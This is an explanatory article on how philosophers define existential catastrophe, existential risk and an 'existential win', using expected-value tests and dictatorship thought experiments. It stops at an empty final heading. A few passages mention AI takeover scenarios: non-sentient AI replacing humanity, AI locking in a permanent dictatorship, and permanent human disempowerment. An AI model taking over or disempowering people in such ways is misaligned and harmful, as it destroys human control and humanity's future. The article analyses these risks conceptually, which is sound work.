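# Existential win and existential catastrophe: how the long-run outcomes are defined and told apart

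## What the two terms mean and where they come from

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or destroys most of its long-term potential. Human extinction in the next century would be one, and on most accounts so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if the population never fell. Existential risk is the chance that such a catastrophe happens. "Existential win" is a looser phrase for the opposite outcome, in which humanity's long-run future goes well. Philosophers have been defining existential catastrophe, and disagreeing about the details, since 2002, but nobody seems to have published a definition of an existential win.

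### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He announced a draft of his first paper on the subject in a Foresight Institute web notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, where he described the topic as "what I call 'existential risks'". The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

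He reached this definition by sorting risks by their scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by whether their effect on the people concerned is endurable or terminal. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

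"Terminal" here includes both death and damage that irreversibly cripples someone's chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for individuals include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. An outcome that did to humankind what a life sentence does to a prisoner would therefore be terminal even if everyone survived. Bostrom excludes horrible events such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

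Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk now threatened "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" makes an exception for a civilisation that runs out of usable energy after a very long and good existence, since physical limits will presumably end every civilisation eventually. Bostrom had already made this exception in 2002, but only in his discussion. The word "desirable" has a larger effect. A vast, rich and technically brilliant future can still count as a catastrophe if it is the wrong sort of future, so applying the definition requires a judgement about which sorts are wrong.

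Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, 2023). Ord dropped the mention of extinction as superfluous, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves treats his definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent. She also notes that Bostrom defined existential risk but never quite defined existential catastrophe, so readers have to reconstruct his definition of the catastrophe from what the risk threatens.

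### The kinds of catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential risks into four kinds. A *bang* is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into what he calls posthumanity, a civilisation with capacities far beyond present ones. In a *shriek*, a posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One of his examples is a single uploaded human mind that makes itself superintelligent and arranges the world to suit its own preferences. A *whimper* is a slow, irrevocable loss of the things we value after a posthuman civilisation has arisen.

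The 2013 paper replaces these with four classes defined in relation to technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Example | Nearest name in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus with long latency and very high mortality kills everyone | Bang |
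| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses after a nuclear war and never rebuilds | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace people, and nobody remains to enjoy the wealth | Shriek, or whimper if a good start decays |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials conquer a thriving civilisation | Whimper |

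The 2013 categories match the older names only approximately. A slow extinction was hard to classify in 2002 because bangs had to be fairly sudden, a requirement the 2013 version drops. Bostrom now divides whimpers into two categories. He calls them flawed realisations if the way humanity reached maturity already made the later decay inevitable, and subsequent ruinations if the start was sound. He also notes that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while identifying a flawed realisation or a subsequent ruination requires a view about what is valuable.

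Ord's list is shorter: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause extinction. A pandemic would cause an unrecoverable collapse if it left a small population living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returned. A totalitarian regime that used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world would be an unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves uses much the same collapse and dictatorship as her usual examples of catastrophes that humanity survives.

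Most cases fit reasonably well into a category on either list, but the two categories don't always match. For example, a stable world government might block all further technology. Bostrom would call this permanent stagnation because humanity never reaches technological maturity. On Ord's list, it looks like a dystopia if life under the government is grim. If life is peaceful and pleasant, none of Ord's three labels fits naturally, although the case may still meet his one-line definition because most of what humanity could have done is no longer possible. People who find it strange to call a comfortable, permanent twenty-first century a catastrophe have a real disagreement with Bostrom that better labels wouldn't resolve.

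### Risk, extinction and the broad sense of "humanity"

An event can count as an existential risk even if it could never have caused a catastrophe. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. In 2002, Bostrom still classed the test as the first man-made existential risk, because he judged risk by the probability that people could reasonably assign given what they knew at the time. By the same reasoning, nuclear war is an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure humankind would survive it.

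Extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. Permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe without extinction. Extinction is not an existential catastrophe if a civilisation dies at the end of the universe's habitable life, or if *Homo sapiens* disappears because it has turned into something else.

Writers on the subject therefore use "humanity" broadly. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life. If evolution or technology changed our descendants so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that would not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. He also suggests that permanently preventing all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, once put the chance of *human* colonisation of the galaxy at nearly zero, but he did not object to that outcome. He hoped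 for successors who had inherited human values and were having fun, and thought "humane" might be a better word than "human".

Greaves adds sentience, the capacity to have experiences, to the requirement of intelligence. Her version has several consequences:

- Successors of another species, or artificial ones, count as humanity if they have the properties that make humans matter morally.
- Location is irrelevant. If Earth became uninhabitable but people were living equally good lives on other planets, humanity would not have gone extinct.
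- Unrelated aliens who flourish in some distant galaxy do not make up for our loss, since the question is how much value disappears with Earth's line of descent and not what share of all the value in the universe that is.

The extra condition can change which kind of catastrophe a story illustrates. The unconscious machines in the table are plausibly intelligent and originated on Earth, so on Bostrom's wording "humanity" continues and the trouble is a flawed realisation. If humanity has to be sentient, the same story is one of human extinction. Greaves adds in a footnote that a takeover by non-sentient AI, with human extinction, would not have to be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. Bostrom's 2013 text suggests a different treatment of benign extinctions. He counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe,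 even one that some theory of value would regard as fairly harmless, because his definition does not require the extinction to be bad all things considered.

An event also differs from the lasting state that follows it. A coup that installs a permanent world dictatorship happens in a particular week, but nearly all the harm comes from the dictatorship's duration. Greaves treats an existential catastrophe as a type of possible event. Most of Bostrom's classes read more like descriptions of a whole course of history, such as "humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity", and such a history may contain no decisive week. Greaves similarly observes that the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would naturally count as an event, while humanity's never founding one is a non-event. A drift into stagnation could therefore be as bad as any catastrophe without having an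 identifiable date.

### Expected value

Much of the argument about these outcomes runs on expected value, which is easy to compute once somebody supplies the numbers. Take each possible future, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only three possible futures: a flourishing one worth 100, a mediocre one worth 40, and early extinction worth 0. If their probabilities are 10%, 25% and 65%, the expected value of the future is

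0.10 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.65 × 0 = 20.

The figure of 20 is an average of the three futures' values, weighted by their probabilities, and none of the futures is itself worth 20. The average changes whenever the probabilities change, even though nobody yet knows which future will happen. This matters because Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

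### A misunderstanding in 2014

The broad meaning of "existential risk" is not obvious to people new to the term. On 16 January 2014, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky's summary of the meeting, edited by the other two, appears in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). Before the meeting, he thought existential risks were events that would "directly and more-or-less immediately wipe out the human race". Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser meant anything that causes humanity to fall drastically short of its potential, including a permanent failure to colonise space. The confusion took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript.

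In Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks and thought the line between those and existential risks mattered little. He argued that any unprecedented worldwide damage might knock civilisation off its upward path for good. For bioterrorism and for climate change, he drew a pie chart with a large portion for global catastrophe and a thin slice for existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepted the charts, but he already counted as existential the part of climate risk in which "we fall down and never climb up again". He pointed out that bangs were only one of the four categories in Bostrom's original paper. Karnofsky replied that common usage did not include whimpers, another of the four.

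So part of Karnofsky's reason for not singling out existential risk was, on Bostrom's definition, itself about existential risk. Some disagreement remained after this was clarified. Yudkowsky argued that the distinction is worth drawing in practice because, if the whole future of the galaxies is worth 1, a threat with a 90% chance of cutting it off is ninety times as serious as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate the probabilities well enough for it to matter.

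The narrow reading also influenced which risks people outside the discussion thought they should work on. Karnofsky described people who had read Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", on the value lost when space colonisation is late or never happens, and concluded that they should concentrate on whatever might literally kill everyone, such as asteroids. Under the broad definition, that conclusion doesn't follow from the essay's premises.

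In the conversation, Yudkowsky described an existential risk as "anything that stops you from colonizing the galaxy", which is a bit too narrow. Unconscious machines could colonise the galaxy efficiently, and Bostrom would still call the result a flawed realisation. Yudkowsky plainly agreed on this point, since he said later in the same meeting that he did not want the galaxies to end up as paperclips.

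Greaves considers the complaint that "existential" is a poor label for cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything, such as a dictatorship under which billions of people go on living. She has some sympathy with it and offers two alternative answers. The first is that the complaint, if correct, calls for a different word, but the broader concept still needs a definition. The second is that the existence of something *is* at stake, namely a flourishing future for humanity. The first answer seems right. The second is weaker than it looks, because almost any loss can be described as the non-existence of something good (a bankruptcy ends the existence of a solvent firm), and it would not have stopped Karnofsky from misreading the term. Greaves keeps "existential" for continuity with the existing literature, and nearly everyone else keeps it too.

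### "Existential win"

The term "existential win" does not come from a comparable paper. People who think about the long-run future use it in informal discussion. The nearest expressions in an academic paper are again Bostrom's, from 2013. He writes that if humanity dies out because of hard physical limits after realising a reasonably large part of its potential, this is an existential success, not a catastrophe. In discussing how confused our present values may be, he also says we may not now know which outcomes "would count as a big win for humanity". He does not formally define either expression. People use "existential win" in at least three senses.

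The least demanding reading of "existential win" is *catastrophe avoided*. Bostrom calls this an "OK outcome", a term he coined for his rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of such an outcome. On this reading, any uncertainty about what counts as a catastrophe is also uncertainty about what counts as a win. The mediocre future in the invented examples above, worth 40 out of a possible 100, is a win if losing the other 60 falls short of a "drastic" loss, and a catastrophe if it doesn't. People could disagree even about a future worth 90, because a tenth of something astronomically large is itself astronomically large. This would mostly stop being a problem if middling futures were very unlikely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines that assumption and argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk depends on it. On this reading there is also no date at which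 the win is secure, since a catastrophe that has not happened by 2100 can still happen in 2101.

Someone may instead use "existential win" to mean *expected value greatly raised*. A win in this sense is an event with a date. Ord and his fellow philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested the name "existential eucatastrophe" for it. Suppose a breakthrough shifts the probabilities in the example to 50% for the flourishing future, 25% for the mediocre one and 25% for extinction. The expected value rises from 20 to 60, which is an enormous gain, but a 25% chance of extinction remains. If extinction then follows, the history contains both an existential win in this sense and an existential catastrophe, because the win only improved the odds.

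On the most demanding reading, *secure and flourishing state reached*, a win is a condition that humanity reaches and stays in. Security here corresponds to what Ord calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is negligible and remains so. Flourishing is a separate requirement, because a civilisation can have either without the other. A world government might remove every threat to human survival but keep its subjects miserable for a million years, which would be secure but a catastrophe on both Bostrom's definition and Ord's. A civilisation might also be rich, free and happy while its political structure was already bound to break up into warring factions. Bostrom calls this ephemeral realisation and lists it among the catastrophes, however good the early centuries are.

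## Measuring the loss in an existential catastrophe

Philosophers agree that the loss in an existential catastrophe has to be enormous, but they have proposed measuring it by whether humanity dies out, or by how much actual value, expected value or potential the future loses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, note that the definitions they compare often agree. The definitions differ in unusual cases, and most of the unusual cases in this literature are dictatorships.

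### Extinction only

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes our descendants to stop existing. This definition is easy to understand and has a natural boundary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a counterexample in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts. The ash makes agriculture impossible for decades, and nobody survives. Under the extinction definition, only the eruption is an existential catastrophe. But humanity had very little left to lose by then, because the takeover had already done most of the damage.

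Greaves adds a case that involves no malicious actor. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer, so each future century would contain far fewer people than it could have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues similarly that mortality alone can't measure the severity of disasters involving AI. It distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and treats existential catastrophe as a set of different endpoints instead of a single scale of damage.

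The death toll is also a poor measure because it leaves out the future lives that extinction would prevent. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. He reasoned that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war would rule out human life for all that time. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, living about a century each, would add up to 10^16 lives over a billion years. The deaths of all eight billion people now alive would be less than a millionth of that total.

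Extinction remains a useful yardstick even for people who reject it as the definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves's broader candidate definitions are all meant to pick out events that are about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. They work only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral views deny.

The measure of loss depends on how "humanity" is defined. Vasco Grilo, commenting in 2024 on Greaves's paper, points out that if it means Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life, another species might evolve and fill that role. He models the wait for such a species as exponentially distributed with a mean of 132 million years, and assumes that one has a billion years to evolve. The chance that none appears in that time is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. On these figures, an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would almost never cause an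 existential catastrophe, even if it killed every human.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of 132 million years. Grilo gets it by doubling the 66 million years since the last mass extinction, which treats the one known rise of a technological species as typical. If the mean were 10 billion years, the chance of no successor would be about 90%, and one observed case can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Bostrom also thought it very far from certain that a replacement would evolve, and even less likely if the disaster killed the great apes too. He added that an intelligent successor might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

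### The value actually lost

Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She defines that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Because this is a difference in value between two outcomes, the definition doesn't require deciding which outcome has zero value.

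This measure is *ex post*, meaning it depends on how events turn out. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent. People living under it could reasonably call the takeover an existential catastrophe, but they couldn't be certain, because they would be wrong if the regime collapsed after thirty years.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord find the same awkwardness in Bostrom's requirement that the destruction of potential be permanent. They imagine a regime taking over and leaving humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. The takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe, since we should try to avoid it for the same reasons we try to avoid existential catastrophes. But if humanity then escapes and recovers, the loss of potential wasn't permanent, so the takeover doesn't meet Bostrom's requirement.

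Greaves's main worry about the ex post definition is that it counts too many events as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The small disturbance to everyone's day affects who is later conceived, and through a chain of events that nobody could have traced, a permanent totalitarian takeover follows a century later. Your help caused the loss of most of the value of the future, so on the ex post definition it was an existential catastrophe.

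Greaves rejects the reply that a catastrophe's harm must be part of the event itself. This requirement would include the Boxing Day tsunami, since most of the deaths were part of it, and exclude the road crossing, since the dictatorship was not. But it would also exclude the central examples, because almost all the harm of extinction, collapse or a takeover lies in what the following ages are like. A better requirement is that the route from the event to the loss be reasonably predictable. But that already depends on what somebody could have expected, and Greaves thinks it more natural to define the loss in terms of expected value from the start.

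The road-crossing example should not worry anyone deciding what to do, because nobody can foresee the disaster, and it is just as possible that refusing to help would have led to one. Existential risk is also forward-looking, even if existential catastrophe isn't. A government deciding whether to guard against takeovers has to estimate how likely one is to last, whichever definition it prefers. So the ex post definition mostly affects what we say about history afterwards.

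### The expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves adds that this must be the expected value *of the future of humanity*. Without that qualification, human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe. If humanity's future has an expected value of 80 and unrelated aliens elsewhere will enjoy lives worth 1,000, extinction would destroy only 80 out of 1,080, or about 7% of the total.

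Greaves's paper, which appeared in *The Monist* in 2024, turns the idea into a test:

E − E_C > α × (E − E_X).

E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C is its expected value if event C happens, and E_X is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if E_C is lower than E by more than a fraction α of the gap between E and E_X, where α is a number below 1.

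Greaves suggests setting α at 90%, and says that 50% would also be reasonable. She regards the vagueness as a merit, because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. The choice can affect whether an event counts as a catastrophe. If E is 80, E_X is 0 and an event lowers expected value to 30, it has removed 62.5% of the gap between E and E_X, so it is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

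Other writers lean towards the higher figure. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord, who sets no exact threshold but requires that most of humanity's potential be lost and very little remain. The paper proposes a separate category for lasting losses that fall short of this, and stresses that they can still be important. Forethought's *Better Futures* describes an existential catastrophe as "a near-total loss of value".

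Because the loss is measured relative to the loss from extinction, it can exceed 100%. Suppose the future has an expected value of 80 and extinction has a value of 0. A takeover that filled the future with misery might lower the expected value to −40. The loss would then be 120 out of 80, or 150%, which is the right result if some futures are worse than no future.

In Greaves's most useful test case, a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and every other outcome, including extinction and the dictatorship, is worth 0. Before the takeover, the probability of a free future is 0.8. Afterwards, a free future happens only if the regime is overthrown.

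| | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a free future | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Expected value of the future | 80 | 1 |
| Value of the best possible future | 100 | 100 |

The takeover removes 79 of the 80 units, about 99%. It is an existential catastrophe at either value of α. It remains one even if the escape later succeeds, because a lucky escape is a separate gain that doesn't change how bad the prospects were when the regime took over.

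Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that if the regime takes over and the remaining hope of escape later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, because each event destroyed most of the expected value remaining at the time. In the example, the first catastrophe destroys 79 units and the second destroys 1. So existential catastrophes under this definition can differ enormously in how much value they destroy, and someone with limited resources should care about the first far more than the second.

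A fixed fraction has the opposite problem when damage comes in stages. Suppose two setbacks each remove 40% of the remaining expected value. With α at 50%, neither is an existential catastrophe, although together they reduce the future's expected value from 80 to 28.8, a loss of 64%. This pattern is not necessarily far-fetched. Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, describes a pandemic that would not by itself end humanity's long-term future but could, combined with failures to deal with other risks, cause a permanent collapse. The natural fix is to apply the test to the whole sequence as one event, but the formula doesn't specify where an event begins and ends.

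### Three readings of "potential"

Most of the literature still defines existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* did so as recently as October 2026. The word "potential" is familiar and avoids any commitment to a decision theory. But Convergence Analysis notes that Ord deliberately declined to say how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves works through three possible answers.

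The first takes humanity's potential to be the value of the best future that remains possible. She illustrates this with a party that you decide not to attend, where you might have met your soulmate. The future in which you spend your lives together is no longer possible. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, and an existential catastrophe is an event that makes the best possible future drastically worse.

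Taken literally, this reading would count almost nothing as an existential catastrophe, because hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble an extinct humanity, so even extinction would leave our potential intact. Counting only live possibilities would avoid this problem, but it requires a threshold for how probable a future must be to count as live. With a cut-off at 2%, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would destroy humanity's potential and one with a 3% chance would leave all of it intact, though their expected values in the numerical example are 1 and 3.

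The narrow escape hatch case shows that this reading fails, even without appealing to quantum mechanics. The best possible future is still worth 100 after the takeover, so humanity has lost nothing if we measure the loss by the best remaining future. Yet almost everyone working on the subject would want to call this case a catastrophe.

Ord evidently wants to include such cases. *The Precipice*, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, covers catastrophes after which "there remains some remote chance of recovery". Ord's later *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* says that existential catastrophes "rule out the chance of a subsequent recovery". Taken strictly, those words would exclude the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, though it seems likelier that Ord was writing loosely than that he had changed his mind. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) also describes losing our potential as "getting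 locked into a bad set of futures". That description is more accurate, but a set of futures doesn't include their probabilities, so it can't distinguish a regime with a 1% chance of escape from one with a 60% chance.

A second reading accounts for probabilities by identifying potential with expected value. Greaves accepts this reading. It makes potential-based definitions equivalent to the expected value definition, so people might as well use the latter directly.

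The remaining proposal, which Ord also considered, is that potential is the expected value of the future *if humanity follows the best possible course of action*. This has some appeal because potential in ordinary speech is about what somebody could do, not what they probably will do, so a lazy student can have great potential. Ord also writes that our potential depends on what humanity can achieve through everyone's combined actions, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022).

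But "everyone" includes the dictators. The best thing humanity could do after a takeover is for the rulers to give up power the next morning, which would make the future worth 100 again. Before the takeover, the best policy would presumably also have led to a free future worth 100, so by this measure the takeover loses no value. Greaves objects more generally that many existential catastrophes are catastrophic precisely because we *don't* expect humanity to behave well afterwards, so assuming good behaviour assumes the problem away. One could limit the assumption to the dictatorship's subjects, who may have only a 1% chance whatever they do. That would restore the right answer in this example, but somebody would have to decide whose conduct to hold fixed, and the decision would have to change from case to case.

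Some of this disagreement is substantive. Convergence Analysis doesn't count a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well as an existential catastrophe. The expected value approach would count an event that made such a future nearly certain as one, because the value is equally absent whether people can't create it or just never do.

### Whose probabilities, and what the event changes

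Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, and different people assign different ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they mean objective probabilities. In 2002, Bostrom used the "best current subjective estimate" and suggested market betting odds as a rough illustration in other contexts, though betting on human extinction would be pointless because nobody would be around to pay the winner. By 2013 he preferred the credence, or degree of belief, that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the available evidence. Greaves mainly uses the similar notion of *evidential probabilities*, which measure how strongly a given body of evidence supports a claim.

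The probability of an existential catastrophe can be much higher than a scientific model's estimate because, as Bostrom notes, the analysis may contain a hidden flaw. As an invented example, suppose a model's estimate for some disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the model's estimate.

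With evidential probabilities, the test for an existential catastrophe has to *suppose* that the event occurs and work out what the future would then be worth, whether or not anyone notices. Greaves shows that defining a catastrophe as an event that causes the evaluator to become much more pessimistic is both too narrow and too broad. Sudden extinction would not count, because nobody would be left to become more pessimistic. If the definition used people's actual beliefs instead of evidential probabilities, a bad day or a tingle in someone's little finger could count, provided it made them pessimistic enough about the future.

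Greaves uses a case she calls secret lock-in to separate the two standard ways of supposing something. A dictatorship has taken over the world and life is grim. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope that it will succeed within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows. The question is whether D, the event in which humanity discovers this, is an existential catastrophe.

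Suppose that, on humanity's evidence, there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime makes the future worth 0 and a successful resistance makes it worth 100, so the expected value is 80. Suppose also that convincing evidence of permanence has a 38% chance of turning up if the regime is permanent and a 0.5% chance if it isn't, perhaps because somebody forges documents. There are four possibilities.

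| Possibility | Probability now | After conditioning on D | After imaging on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, regime permanent | 7.6% | 95% | 20% |
| Evidence found but misleading | 0.4% | 5% | 80% |
| No evidence found, regime permanent | 12.4% | 0 | 0 |
| No evidence found, regime can fall | 79.6% | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | **80** | **5** | **80** |

*Conditioning*, the ordinary way to update on news, discards the possibilities in which nobody finds the evidence and scales up the others in proportion. Since 7.6 is nineteen times 0.4, the chance of permanence becomes 95% and expected value falls to 5. This loss of almost 94% makes the discovery an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%.

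*Counterfactual imaging* instead estimates how things would be if the event happened, holding fixed everything the event doesn't cause. It takes each possibility in which nobody finds the evidence and moves its probability to the situation that would have resulted if somebody had. Finding a document can't make permanent a regime that would otherwise have fallen, so the 79.6% moves to the row in which the evidence misleads people, and the chance of permanence stays at 20%. Expected value is still 80, so there is no loss.

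Greaves prefers imaging because she thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it. She warns against the plausible thought "if we found such evidence, the regime would probably be permanent", because it involves reasoning backwards from the evidence to what must already have been the case.

The same pattern appears in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking one box is evidence that the fortune is there but doesn't put it there, so conditioning favours taking one box while imaging favours taking both. People who would take one box may find imaging less appealing here, though they could still agree that getting evidence of a catastrophe is not itself a catastrophe.

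The calculation assumes that the discovery changes only what people believe. If it also demoralised the resistance so badly that even a vulnerable regime had only a one in four chance of falling, expected value under imaging would drop from 80 to 20. With α at 50%, the discovery would then be an existential catastrophe, and rightly so, because the discovery itself would have made the regime less likely to fall.

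The test's result for the takeover still depends on how the takeover is described. Suppose the evidence beforehand already suggested that a takeover would have a 20% chance of being permanent and would otherwise be a passing misfortune. Then imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" leaves an expected value of about 80, so the test isn't met. Imaging on "a *permanent* dictatorship takes over" lowers the expected value to 0. In secret lock-in, both descriptions refer to the same event, but the test gives the answer Greaves wants only if the description includes the secret that the dictatorship is permanent.

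### Objective chances and catastrophes already known

Objective chances would avoid that difficulty, because the chance that the dictatorship lasts can be close to 1 even if nobody has any reason to think so. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of the future, calculated with objective chances, falls by more than the fraction α. In secret lock-in, the expected value falls when the takeover happens. The later discovery isn't a catastrophe, because it doesn't lower the chance of recovery. This definition also avoids the choice between conditioning and imaging on the event, because the chances themselves change over time.

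Specifying these chances is difficult. Greaves suggests using chances from a higher level of description than fundamental physics, at which a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads whatever its atoms are going to do. President Kennedy was presumably talking about something similar when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chances can't be the probabilities of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, and no event has ever lowered the expected value of anything.

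But chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences are all higher-level descriptions, and they might assign different chances. Perhaps one level is the right one for this purpose, or perhaps an event is a catastrophe only relative to a level. Greaves thinks either answer could be made to work, but that both need more development. On balance she stays with evidential probabilities and imaging, because she thinks the question of levels complicates matters unhelpfully, though she says other readers could reasonably choose differently.

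One reason to do so is what she calls the problem of old catastrophes. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. In 2023, someone asks whether it was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so assuming that it happened changes no probabilities. The measured loss is therefore zero, and the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe even though it was the worst event in history.

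The direct reply is to use the evidence people had before the takeover and say that the event *was* an existential catastrophe relative to that earlier date. Greaves also notes that philosophers of science have the same difficulty with old evidence. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability, but evidence that everyone already accepts can't raise a theory's probability, even though it plainly supports some theories. She expects that whatever solves the scientific problem will solve this one. That is a reasonable expectation, and in the meantime, using the earlier evidence gives the right answer for 2010.

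### Where the choice of definition affects decisions

Conditioning and imaging give different results for the discovery in secret lock-in, but the difference needn't affect what to do. Shutting down every investigation would prevent the discovery, which someone who used conditioning might think of as reducing existential risk. But the regime would be just as likely to be permanent, and the future would still be worth 80 in expectation.

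An honest investigation gives the same result. It has an 8% chance of finding the evidence, which would lower expected value to 5, and a 92% chance of not finding it, which would raise expected value to about 86.5. The weighted average is 80. As Greaves puts it, we plausibly can't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. The label "existential catastrophe" could mislead only someone who worked from a list of "existential catastrophes to prevent" and never asked what preventing each one would achieve.

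The choice of evidence matters for decisions. In the secret lock-in case, a member of the inner circle knows that the future is worth 0 on its present course, while the resistance reasonably estimates its value at 80. Greaves accepts that whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on who is evaluating it and when. Two people can therefore use the same definition and the same values and still disagree about which events are catastrophes, because one knows more than the other.

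Narrow definitions have the largest effect on priorities. A foundation that worked only on extinction would ignore permanent dictatorships. If it measured potential by the best future still possible, it would ignore every dictatorship that left any chance of escape, and perhaps extinction too.

The exact value of α matters less, provided people don't treat it as the point at which a loss becomes important, but Arepo argues that the terminology encourages them to do so. Events differ greatly in how likely they are, how much they reduce humanity's prospects and how easily anyone could prevent them, so ranking them requires estimates of all three, whether or not they qualify as "existential". For example, a disaster with a 2% chance of happening might destroy 99% of the future's expected value, while a setback with a 50% chance might destroy 10%. At any plausible α, only the disaster is an existential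 catastrophe. But the expected loss is about 2% from the disaster and 5% from the setback, so if both were equally easy to prevent, the setback should take priority.

Arepo's second complaint is that if "unrecoverable" means only "unlikely to recover", we may already be in an unrecoverable state, since some estimates of our prospects are very low. Greaves's test largely avoids this problem because it measures how far an event lowers expected value, not how low it already is. A pessimist who thinks humanity has only a 5% chance of a good future can still ask which events would take away most of that 5%.

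## Measuring the gain in an existential win

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an *existential eucatastrophe* as an event that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". Their definition is the most exact published counterpart of existential catastrophe. For a pessimist who gives humanity only a 5% chance of a good future, an event that raised that chance enough would qualify. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, adding the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn. *Existential hope*, the counterpart of existential risk, is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

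### How large the gain has to be

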